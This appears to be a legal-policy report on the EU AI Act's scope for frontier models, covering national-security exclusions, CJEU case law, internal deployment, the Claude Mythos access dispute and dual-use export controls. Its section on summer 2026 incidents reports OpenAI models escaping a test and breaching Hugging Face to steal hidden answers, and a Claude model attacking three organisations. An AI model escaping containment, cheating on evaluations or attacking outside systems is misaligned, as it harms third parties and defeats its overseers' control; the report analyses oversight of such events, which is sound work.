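If a company offers a frontier model in the EU through an API, a hospital's software supplier could build it into a tool that ranks emergency patients. A police force could use another product based on the model to judge how reliable evidence is. An intelligence service could use the model to search intercepted messages for signs of terrorist plots, and an army contractor could build it into a tool that proposes targets.

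The model's provider has the same duties whichever of the four customers is buying. Under Article 53, it must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Because the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, the testing, mitigation, reporting and security duties in Article 55 also apply. The duties that apply to the finished system and its user depend on the customer.

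| Customer and use | Duties on the system's supplier | Duties on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, ranking emergency patients | High-risk duties from December 2027, including risk management, data quality and documentation | Human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping from the same date |
| Police force, judging evidence | The same high-risk duties; the prohibitions apply already | The same user duties; the prohibitions apply already |
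| Intelligence service, searching messages | None if the system serves only national security; the full set if the supplier also offers it to the police | None under the Act |
| Army contractor, proposing targets | None while the tool serves only defence | None under the Act |

A police force cannot avoid the AI Act by describing its work as security. According to the European Commission, the Act covers law enforcement, including the prevention of threats to public security, and the activities of EU agencies such as Europol. An intelligence service keeps its exemption if it hires a private firm to run a search. However, if a defence contractor sells the image analysis from its targeting tool to a coastguard for finding shipwrecked sailors, that product comes within the Act.

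The model provider may find it hard to perform its duties when it serves the two exempt customers. Suppose the intelligence service uses the model to break into a power company's network and this causes a blackout. Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents, but the provider may never hear of this one. If it does, the state will probably cite its responsibility for national security and forbid disclosure. The duty to report would still formally apply, but the AI Office would learn nothing from the incident.

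Customers of this kind may also want a different model. In the United States, as Besliu notes, Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a provider made a version with fewer safeguards only for a European army, the unsettled question about models and systems would matter, because no civilian sale would bring that version within the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a contractor that retrained the model itself would become its provider if it used more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few contractors would come near that threshold with a frontier model.

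### Privacy International (C-623/17) and La Quadrature du Net (C-511/18)

The Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled on how far governments can rely on Article 4(2), though in cases about telephone and internet records. British law allowed the security and intelligence agencies to obtain traffic and location data in bulk from telecoms companies. Such data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. French and Belgian laws required companies to store such data. Privacy groups challenged these laws under the EU's directive on electronic privacy, and several governments replied that the directive did not apply because national security was their sole responsibility.

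On 6 October 2020 the Court disagreed, holding that the directive applies when a state orders telecoms providers to store data or pass them to intelligence agencies (CJEU, *Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). In La Quadrature du Net it reasoned that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The directive applies if the state places processing duties on a company, but not if the state intercepts communications itself without placing such duties on providers. Interception of that kind is largely a matter for national law. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) describes the remaining exemption as a narrow one for the activities of intelligence agencies.

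The Court rejected the governments' position on scope but left them considerable power. It ruled out indiscriminate transfers of data to the agencies, and indiscriminate storage as a routine precaution. But it allowed a state to order general storage when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Such an order must last no longer than strictly necessary and be open to review by a court or an independent body.

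La Quadrature du Net also defines national security as the protection of the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Later judgments excluded road safety and the organisation of the courts from this definition.

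In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that this definition separates national from public security. EU texts describe public security in almost the same terms, with the same interests and kinds of threat. The Court distinguishes the two by treating threats to national security as graver and more specific, and risks to public security as general and permanent. A supplier cannot know, when it first sells a system, which kind of threat the buyer will face. For example, a gang that encrypts one hospital's files threatens public security, whereas a hacking campaign against a country's power grid threatens national security, and both might use the same AI model to write the same exploit.

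### Does the AI Act contradict the Court?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exclusion is broader than EU case law allows. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private firm that runs AI surveillance for an intelligence service. In La Quadrature du Net, however, EU law applied because private companies were involved. Vogiatzoglou maintains that this case law has the rank of primary law and overrides the Act, so a future judgment might narrow the exclusion to match it. The member states had tried similar wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy that never became law.

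In the CJEU case on the directive on electronic privacy, the governments relied on the Court's 2006 judgment about airline passengers' data, which had placed the transfers outside the EU's old data protection directive even though private airlines made them. The Court replied that the two directives were worded differently. The old one excluded all processing for defence and state security, whoever carried it out, while the directive on electronic privacy required a distinction between companies and the state. The scope of each law therefore depended on its text. The exclusion in the AI Act resembles the one in the old directive, and lawmakers plainly intended it to cover private firms.

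The judgments also concern national measures that conflicted with existing EU law, and they do not oblige lawmakers to extend every new law to national security. Constantino and van der Linden reach the more modest and safer conclusion that the treaty did not require lawmakers to exempt these systems from the Act. If that is right, a court will probably leave the exclusion in place, but lawmakers could narrow it by an ordinary amendment.

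Other EU law still applies to the exempt systems. Vogiatzoglou points out that a firm handling personal data for an intelligence service generally remains bound by data protection law, because the Court's narrower reading applies to that law. This protects the people whose data the firm processes, but it does not establish whether the model can break into networks or help someone grow a pathogen.

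The 2020 judgments also affect states that want to act against a dangerous model. If a government ordered a provider to withdraw a model from national territory on national security grounds, the order would bind a private company that trades under EU law. By the Court's reasoning, EU law would therefore apply, and the government would have to show that the order was proportionate. The Court has not yet decided such a case about AI, but a member state seems to have much more freedom over the AI its own agencies use than over companies whose models it considers dangerous.

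### The case for leaving defence to states and international law

Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law already governs the use of lethal force and is therefore the more appropriate framework. The main treaties are the Hague Regulations of 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 36 of the first additional protocol also requires a state to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it, which is the closest equivalent in this body of law to a test before release.

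Product law is poorly suited to weapons. A safety assessment under the AI Act examines whether a product endangers health, which weapons are designed to do. A market regulator would also need access to plans that governments keep secret even from allies. Even with the exclusion, armies are still subject to rules. Gambula told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory", and that states can choose to adopt common European standards.

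Constantino and van der Linden are unconvinced by the appeal to international law. They doubt that the prospect of a trial restrains anyone in a war, since tribunals act years after the event, if at all. The law of armed conflict also applies mainly during armed conflict, so it does little to regulate agencies' peacetime intelligence work or how well a contractor guards a model's weights.

ECNL objects on different grounds, describing the Act's requirements as very basic and intended mostly to make systems accurate, robust and secure. Soldiers need those qualities at least as much as hospitals do. This argument is persuasive for systems that companies sell, but much less so for decisions about the use of force. The 2009 directives suggest that the EU could have regulated the sale of defence systems and left their use to states.

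The exclusion may have less practical effect than both sides assume. Vogiatzoglou observes that a supplier serving both the police and an intelligence service would have to maintain two products to benefit from it, which may not be worth the expense. The argument is stronger for frontier models, because training one is so expensive that a provider has good reason to sell the same weights to everybody, in which case Article 55 applies to them anyway.

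### What member states have done with their power

National security is the responsibility of the member states. Some have written their own rules, though mostly for other purposes.

The clearest example is the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017, which allows the services to use algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order. It also requires them to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and that their models are trustworthy. Constantino and van der Linden compare these duties to the AI Act's articles on human oversight and accuracy, and accept that further EU rules might add little there. They worry more about states with a poor record of controlling their intelligence services.

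France passed a law in 2015 that lets its intelligence services run algorithms over telecoms data to detect terrorist threats, with the prime minister's authorisation. The Court considered this power in *La Quadrature du Net* and accepted such analysis only during a serious threat and subject to independent review. Italy's general AI law of 2025 exempts national security and defence activities, although they must still respect fundamental rights. Slovenia has only a proposal from the campaign group Danes je nov dan, which asked the government for a strict protocol defining when agencies may use AI for national security (EDRi, *The AI Act isn't enough*, 2025).

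The Dutch and French laws protect people against surveillance. Neither requires a service to test whether a frontier model can hack or help with biological weapons before adopting it, and both date from before such models existed. Defence ministries may well have unpublished internal rules on these points. The public record therefore cannot establish that member states have neglected the subject, but little in it suggests that national law covers what the AI Act leaves out.

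### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The exclusion also recurs in international bodies, for the older reason that states rarely give general-purpose organisations a role in military affairs. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Article 1(d) of its 1949 Statute puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. When it drafted a treaty on AI, it could not cover national defence without exceeding the Statute.

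States began signing the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. States "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though they may choose to, and those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law. Constantino and van der Linden note that a draft of December 2023 would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. The final text omits the word "essential".

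Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, does not exclude national security. It allows governments to restrict certain rights on that ground and lets judges examine whether they went too far. Since all EU member states are parties to it, people wronged by a security service's AI may still have a case at the European Court of Human Rights. However, the court acts after someone's rights have suffered, and it has no means of testing models.

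The UN General Assembly has addressed civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. Its resolution of March 2024 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI covers only "the non-military domain". In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to produce an annual summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel's mandate is also limited to the non-military domain, and its reports may not prescribe policy.

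Dual-use models fall only partly within the panel's mandate. The panel can presumably report on how much a commercial model would help a criminal hacker, because people buy and use that model as a civilian product. Assessing how an army had adapted the same model to attack enemy networks would exceed the mandate. The resolution on military AI did not create a comparable panel to do that work.

### A mapping of twenty jurisdictions

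National laws outside the EU often contain similar exclusions. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report that exemptions comparable to the AI Act's recur across their sample of "AI middle powers", economies that influence how others use and regulate AI but host no developer of frontier models. The sample includes Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and the EU.

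Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statutes, guidance and strategies for provisions on general-purpose AI. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence to distinguish countries without a rule from countries that nobody had examined. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

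Most of the jurisdictions address the same subjects, but few of them impose binding duties. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, yet only 22 per cent of all provisions are in binding law. The contrast is sharpest for evaluation, where Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions, of which six are binding and only two apply to the company that built the model. Those two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law on AI. The Korean provision contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on developers. The Korean law applies to a broad class of AI businesses that includes developers, which may explain the discrepancy.

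Several of the other findings bear directly on dangerous capabilities:

- Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions allow or require self-assessment.
- Only two provisions mention testing how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the most relevant test for biological weapons.
- Prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for misuse.
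- Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

The sample was not random, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The counts measure the number of provisions, not their strictness, so they are a better guide to where duties are missing than to how well any country controls its risks.

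The most important limit for dual-use models is that Schwab and colleagues deliberately excluded every instrument on defence or national security. Governments often do not publish such rules, so the researchers could not have told a secret rule from a missing one. Their results therefore describe only civilian governance. In Britain, for example, they record that the AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Any powers the Ministry of Defence or the intelligence agencies hold over the same models would not appear in the data.

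## Models that are withheld from the market

A developer can use a frontier model while keeping it off the market. Researchers call this internal deployment when only the developer's own staff have access. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available within OpenAI for six months before its release. A developer can also share a model with a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

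The EU AI Act may not apply in either situation, because its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the Union market. This requires the provider to supply the model as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers for its own staff has not supplied it to anyone in the ordinary sense of the word.

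Sharing a model with partners is more likely to count as placing it on the market. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so giving the model to one German bank would probably be enough. Giving it to banks that use it only in the United States would not count, however many there were. Whether the Act covers a restricted release can therefore depend on who the partners are, which may never be made public.

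The gap matters because, as Pistillo observes, internal models are often the most capable of their time, and companies can use them to design and train their successors. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. California's law on frontier models expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act has no such provision.

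### Four readings that would cover internal deployment

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the question as open and finds four phrases in Article 2(1) that might bring internal deployment under the Act.

The most natural candidate is "putting into service". Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who put AI systems into service in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If an American developer gives its engineers in Dublin an internal-only coding agent, it has arguably supplied a system for its own use in the Union, and the Act also applies to foreign providers. Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". They might consider where the staff sit, where the servers are, or both.

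"Placing on the market" is harder to apply to internal use. Pistillo notes that the Commission's handbook on product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Another EU regulation counts goods that a trader uses in its own business. On that basis, a company could place a system on the market by making it available to its own staff for work. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give this reading some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include using one for internal processes. But Pistillo doubts that the phrase naturally means this, and the reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

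Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" of AI systems in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their authority, except for personal use, so a developer whose Dublin office uses an internal system seems to qualify. This reading is quite convincing, but it has little effect because a deployer's duties mostly concern high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. None of them requires a company to test whether a model can hack or to protect its weights from theft.

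Finally, Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. Pistillo imagines a foreign developer that runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe to use. This is the only one of the four readings that could reach a system running entirely in California and used only by staff there. Recital 22 limits this reading to output intended for use in the Union, so a research memo sent to Dublin would count, but an accidental effect in Europe probably would not.

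### Recital 97 and the step from system to model

All four readings concern AI systems, but Article 55 applies to models, and for models Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models from its definition while a company uses them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Pistillo uses Recital 97 to close this gap. Under the recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Nearly every useful internal deployment involves such a system, because a bare model can do little until engineers connect it to code, data and computing power. If the Dublin engineers' coding agent is a system in service, the model inside it would come under Article 55.

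The best argument against this conclusion is in the same recital, in a passage that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Under that passage, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A small team that studies how neural networks work could rely on this exemption. A company whose engineers use the model to write the software behind a chatbot would have more trouble relying on it, since that work looks essential to a product.

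The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. This seems to remove the exemption for the models at issue, although a company could reply that no obligation is "relevant" until it places the model on the market. Recitals are also not binding, and the articles never state that internal use amounts to placing a model on the market.

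### The research exemptions in Article 2(6) and 2(8)

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might argue that using a model to develop better models is scientific research. Pistillo answers that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and that the Act covers systems used for the latter once they are in service.

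The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas scaling up a production process is product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure would be scientific research. Running thousands of AI agents to speed up the training of a commercial model would be product development.

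The analogy is suggestive at best. Computing has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and a recital in the EU's data protection regulation, which Pistillo also mentions, counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Apollo Research's own summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), accepts that the Commission might include research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. The word "sole" is a firmer obstacle for developers, because few companies could show that they built a general-purpose model for only one purpose, particularly if they later sell it.

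Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research agrees that this covers experiments, the main training run and later adjustments to a model's behaviour, but argues that the exemption ends with any deployment, internal or external. That seems right for systems but is less certain for a bare model, because the Act does not mention putting a general-purpose model into service. The argument for models therefore again depends on Recital 97.

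The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A developer that tests a new agent on the live internet could lose the exemption even if it has no customers.

### Which readings hold up

Only the "putting into service" reading leads to Article 55 without giving ordinary words a strange meaning, and it still depends on Recital 97 for the last step. The deployer and output readings are plausible but would trigger the wrong duties. If a court accepted the "putting into service" reading, the consequences for a model trained in the United States would be roughly as follows.

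| Who uses the model | Does Article 55 apply? |
|---|---|
| Only researchers testing it in a sealed environment | No, although a later EU release would make the provider answerable for risks from development |
| Staff in California, for everyday work | Probably not |
| Staff in Dublin, for everyday work | Probably |
| Staff in Dublin, with a model built purely for scientific study | No |
| One business customer in Germany | Very probably |

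The difference in legal treatment between California and Dublin is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a thief who stole the weights could do the same damage in either case. A developer could also avoid the rules by blocking its European offices from using the model, and would lose little.

The AI Office might not learn that a withheld model exists. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. This usually happens during training, long before release. But the duty applies only to providers within the Act's scope, and a company with no plans for the EU market could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission. An amendment that expressly mentioned internal use, as California's law does, would be more reliable than any of Pistillo's readings of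 the Act.

### Claude Mythos and the EU, April to September 2026

The Mythos case shows how these rules worked when a company shared a model with a few partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early users included Cisco and the security company Dragos, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). EU institutions asked for access but did not get it.

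LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee that the office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its own model with similar abilities.

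Commission officials pointed to 2 August, when the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers. A spokesperson promised that the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", as Agence Europe reported. At that time only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

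Anthropic promised ENISA access to a newer version, Mythos 5, in about June. That month a US export order suspended two of Anthropic's models, and Constantin reports that the order cut ENISA off while some early testers kept the preview version. An EU regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out the technical means by which providers must give the Commission's evaluators access to a model, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

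ENISA received Mythos 5 in September and was already testing it on the 10th, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations lasted five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had meanwhile produced version 5.1, which ENISA still could not use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

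### What kept the EU waiting

The delay occurred partly because nobody could enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, although they had applied since August 2025. Even if Mythos was on the EU market in April, the Commission could only request voluntary compliance for the next four months.

Anthropic's choices explain more of the EU's lack of access. No EU law stopped the company from giving ENISA the preview version in April, when it was already sharing the model with others. OpenAI's offer in May shows that a developer could volunteer access. The US order was a legal obstacle, but it was issued under American law two months after the EU's difficulties began. The AI Office had its powers by September, so the timing of those powers cannot explain why version 5.1 remained closed that month.

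The Commission can demand access to a model only if it falls within the scope of the AI Act. For Mythos Preview, that depended on whether Anthropic had supplied it to anyone for use in the EU. Cisco and Dragos are both American, although Cisco has large European operations.

The other limit is that, even if Mythos were plainly on the market, the Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 would not entitle ENISA to use them to look for flaws in European power grids and hospitals. A cybersecurity agency would want that help most, but a company can meet every duty in the Act and still decline to provide it. ENISA's access in September seems to have been negotiated, and none of the reports describes an order under Article 92.

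It is uncertain how much the EU lost by waiting. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the parliamentary committee that companies were successfully patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models. Sioli was more worried and expected other models to gain similar abilities soon and strain Europe's defences.

### The incidents of summer 2026

During the summer, models that their developers were still testing entered other organisations' systems. In the best documented case, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. The Next Web reports that two models, including the flagship Sol, broke in to steal the hidden answers to the test. According to Tech Policy Press, this was the first reported case of an AI agent doing such a thing on its own.

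According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In neither case had the developer told the model to attack an outside company. No customer caused the harm either, so duties that begin with a sale were poorly suited to preventing it.

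### The AI Office's information requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of receiving them. By 9 September it had sent requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to selected developers of the most advanced models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

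*KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report of 9 October, stated that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Stanciuc dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission most likely sent a general round of requests in August or early September and a second round about the incidents, though the reports do not always separate the two.

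In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin notes that the security questions include whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, had held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. The experts warned that leading companies had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

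By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that they could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies.

### Does an escape bring a model under the Act?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public on 14 October. Its main critic of the Commission's position is Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Scannell argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that calling such an escape "putting into service" would be "a bit of a stretch".

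An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

On the wording of the Act, Scannell has the better argument. Both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" require somebody to supply something, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Harm to the Union market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but Article 2 does not make it a ground for applying the Act. The exception for testing in real-world conditions adds little to the case for applying the Act, because OpenAI meant the test to stay in a closed environment. The comparison with a virus may even favour the companies,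 because when a virus escapes, the authorities can usually rely on rules that already governed the laboratory, whereas Article 2(8) exempts the AI developer's laboratory.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better route. For a model on the market, the duty to assess risks also covers those from its development, and signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess them throughout the model's life, including before release. If OpenAI later sold one of the escaped models in the EU, the breach would be evidence of whether it had assessed the risks properly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter similarly described the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

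That case could be simpler if European customers already had Sol when it escaped, because the exemption for testing before release would no longer have covered OpenAI's tests of it. The company could still argue that it was testing a new version. Euronews described the models as not yet on the EU market, while The Next Web called Sol a flagship.

Fines would also be difficult, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Act's provision on fines for model providers began to apply on 2 August. EU law does not allow penalties that did not apply at the time of the offence. The Commission would therefore be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment for a model still on sale.

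The information requests have a stronger legal basis, because both companies sell other models in the EU and how they contain and monitor their models is relevant to whether those products comply. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen declared in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. She was too confident. The rules may be adequate if a company eventually releases its model in Europe, but if it never does, the Commission would have to rely on the arguments about internal deployment, which no court has tested.

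Under laws against computer break-ins, a victim's ability to sue does not depend on whether the model was for sale. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, Bot Mutiny reports, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such claims come after the damage, however, and do not require a developer to show anyone its test environment beforehand.

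### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

A model can also create a danger without escaping. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

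The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

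The AI Act probably did not require the companies to tell anyone. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to events that have led to harm, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a mathematical discovery has not yet harmed anybody. If the models were still in testing, Article 2(8) would also exempt that work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but only in their own products. No general US statute requires a person who finds a flaw in an encryption method to report it, although the companies may have had government contracts that required them to report it.

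Telling one government and withholding the methods was defensible, because early publication could have helped attackers. But the companies decided whom to tell, and nothing in EU law gave European authorities a clear right to be told at the same time. If either company later sells its model in the EU, Article 55 will require it to assess the model's ability to break encryption. Until then, the Commission can send questions about the companies' other products, but it would have to know enough to ask about an unreleased model.

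## How the European Union came to control dual-use exports

Unlike the AI Act, which applies when someone supplies a model inside the Union, export control applies when something leaves it. European governments were licensing sales of machine tools and computers for security reasons decades before anyone drafted a law on AI. The EU's competence is firmer over export control than over the internal market, although national officials still decide on nearly every licence.

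### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

A control list names the items that need a licence before export. Its entries describe items by their technical specifications, such as furnaces that work above a certain temperature or computers above a certain speed, and exporters compare their products with these descriptions. The EU's list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. It contains more than 1,800 items, including software and "technology" (the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item).

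An individual licence covers one exporter and one customer, while a global licence lets one exporter ship to many customers or countries. A general licence is a standing permission for low-risk trade, and companies that meet its conditions only have to register or send a notice. Before granting an individual licence, officials consider who the buyer is, what the buyer wants the item for and how easily it could end up with somebody else.

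Lists go out of date, and a determined buyer can often make do with equipment just below the thresholds, so governments also use catch-all controls. These require a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected use or user. A pump that needs no licence when sold to a dairy may need one if the exporter's government suspects that the customer makes nerve gas. Catch-all controls are the easiest part of export law to apply to AI, since nobody has to define a dangerous model in advance.

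### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

A country achieves little by refusing to sell a machine if its neighbour will sell the same one. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on common lists, and a government that wanted to allow the export of a listed item to the bloc needed the consent of all the others.

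Companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape propellers for both cargo ships and submarines. American officials later blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines.

CoCom dissolved in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc. In 1995, governments agreed on its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. They adopt the control lists by consensus and tell each other about certain sales, but none can veto another's exports. Three other groups cover narrower subjects: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons.

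All four regimes are informal. A list binds companies only after a state, or the EU, has written it into law.

### The two-part system of 1994

The European single market made purely national controls hard to sustain. *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods* (Koutrakos, 2000) explains that a company in a strict country could send its goods to a lenient one and export them from there. The lenient country would gain business, and the others would be tempted to relax their own rules or bring back checks on trade within Europe. In July 1994, a British minister told Parliament that governments would build "a strong external control fence around the Community" (Hansard, 1994).

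The governments disagreed about the legal basis for these export controls. Dual-use goods are industrial products, but refusing to sell them to a particular country is an act of foreign policy. If the controls belonged to the common commercial policy, the European Community (the EU's predecessor in trade matters) had exclusive competence, ministers could decide by majority, and the Court of Justice could review their decisions. Under the common foreign and security policy, ministers had to decide unanimously and the Court had no jurisdiction.

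The Council used both trade law and foreign policy to control dual-use exports. *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (Council of the European Union, 1994) set out the licensing procedure as trade law. A foreign-policy decision adopted the same day, Decision 94/942/CFSP (Council of the European Union, 1994), contained the list of goods, the favoured destinations and the guidelines for granting licences. The lists were placed in the decision because, according to the regulation's preamble, their content was "of a strategic nature" and so a matter for the member states.

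The authorities of the exporter's home country granted the licence, which was valid throughout the Community. If the goods were in another member state, its authorities could in many cases object within ten working days, and their objection was binding. The regulation also had a catch-all clause for goods that might be used for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or for missiles to deliver them.

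Koutrakos considers the split between the regulation and its guidelines legally flawed. The guidelines determined how the regulation worked in practice, but they were in a separate instrument over which the Court supposedly had no jurisdiction. To help its own industry, a government could refuse a licence to a competitor, who might have no effective remedy. Koutrakos argues that the Court could have interpreted the guidelines by treating them as part of the regulation. That seems persuasive, since the two texts formed an integrated system under their own terms, but the Court never had to decide the point.

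### Werner, Leifer and Centro-Com

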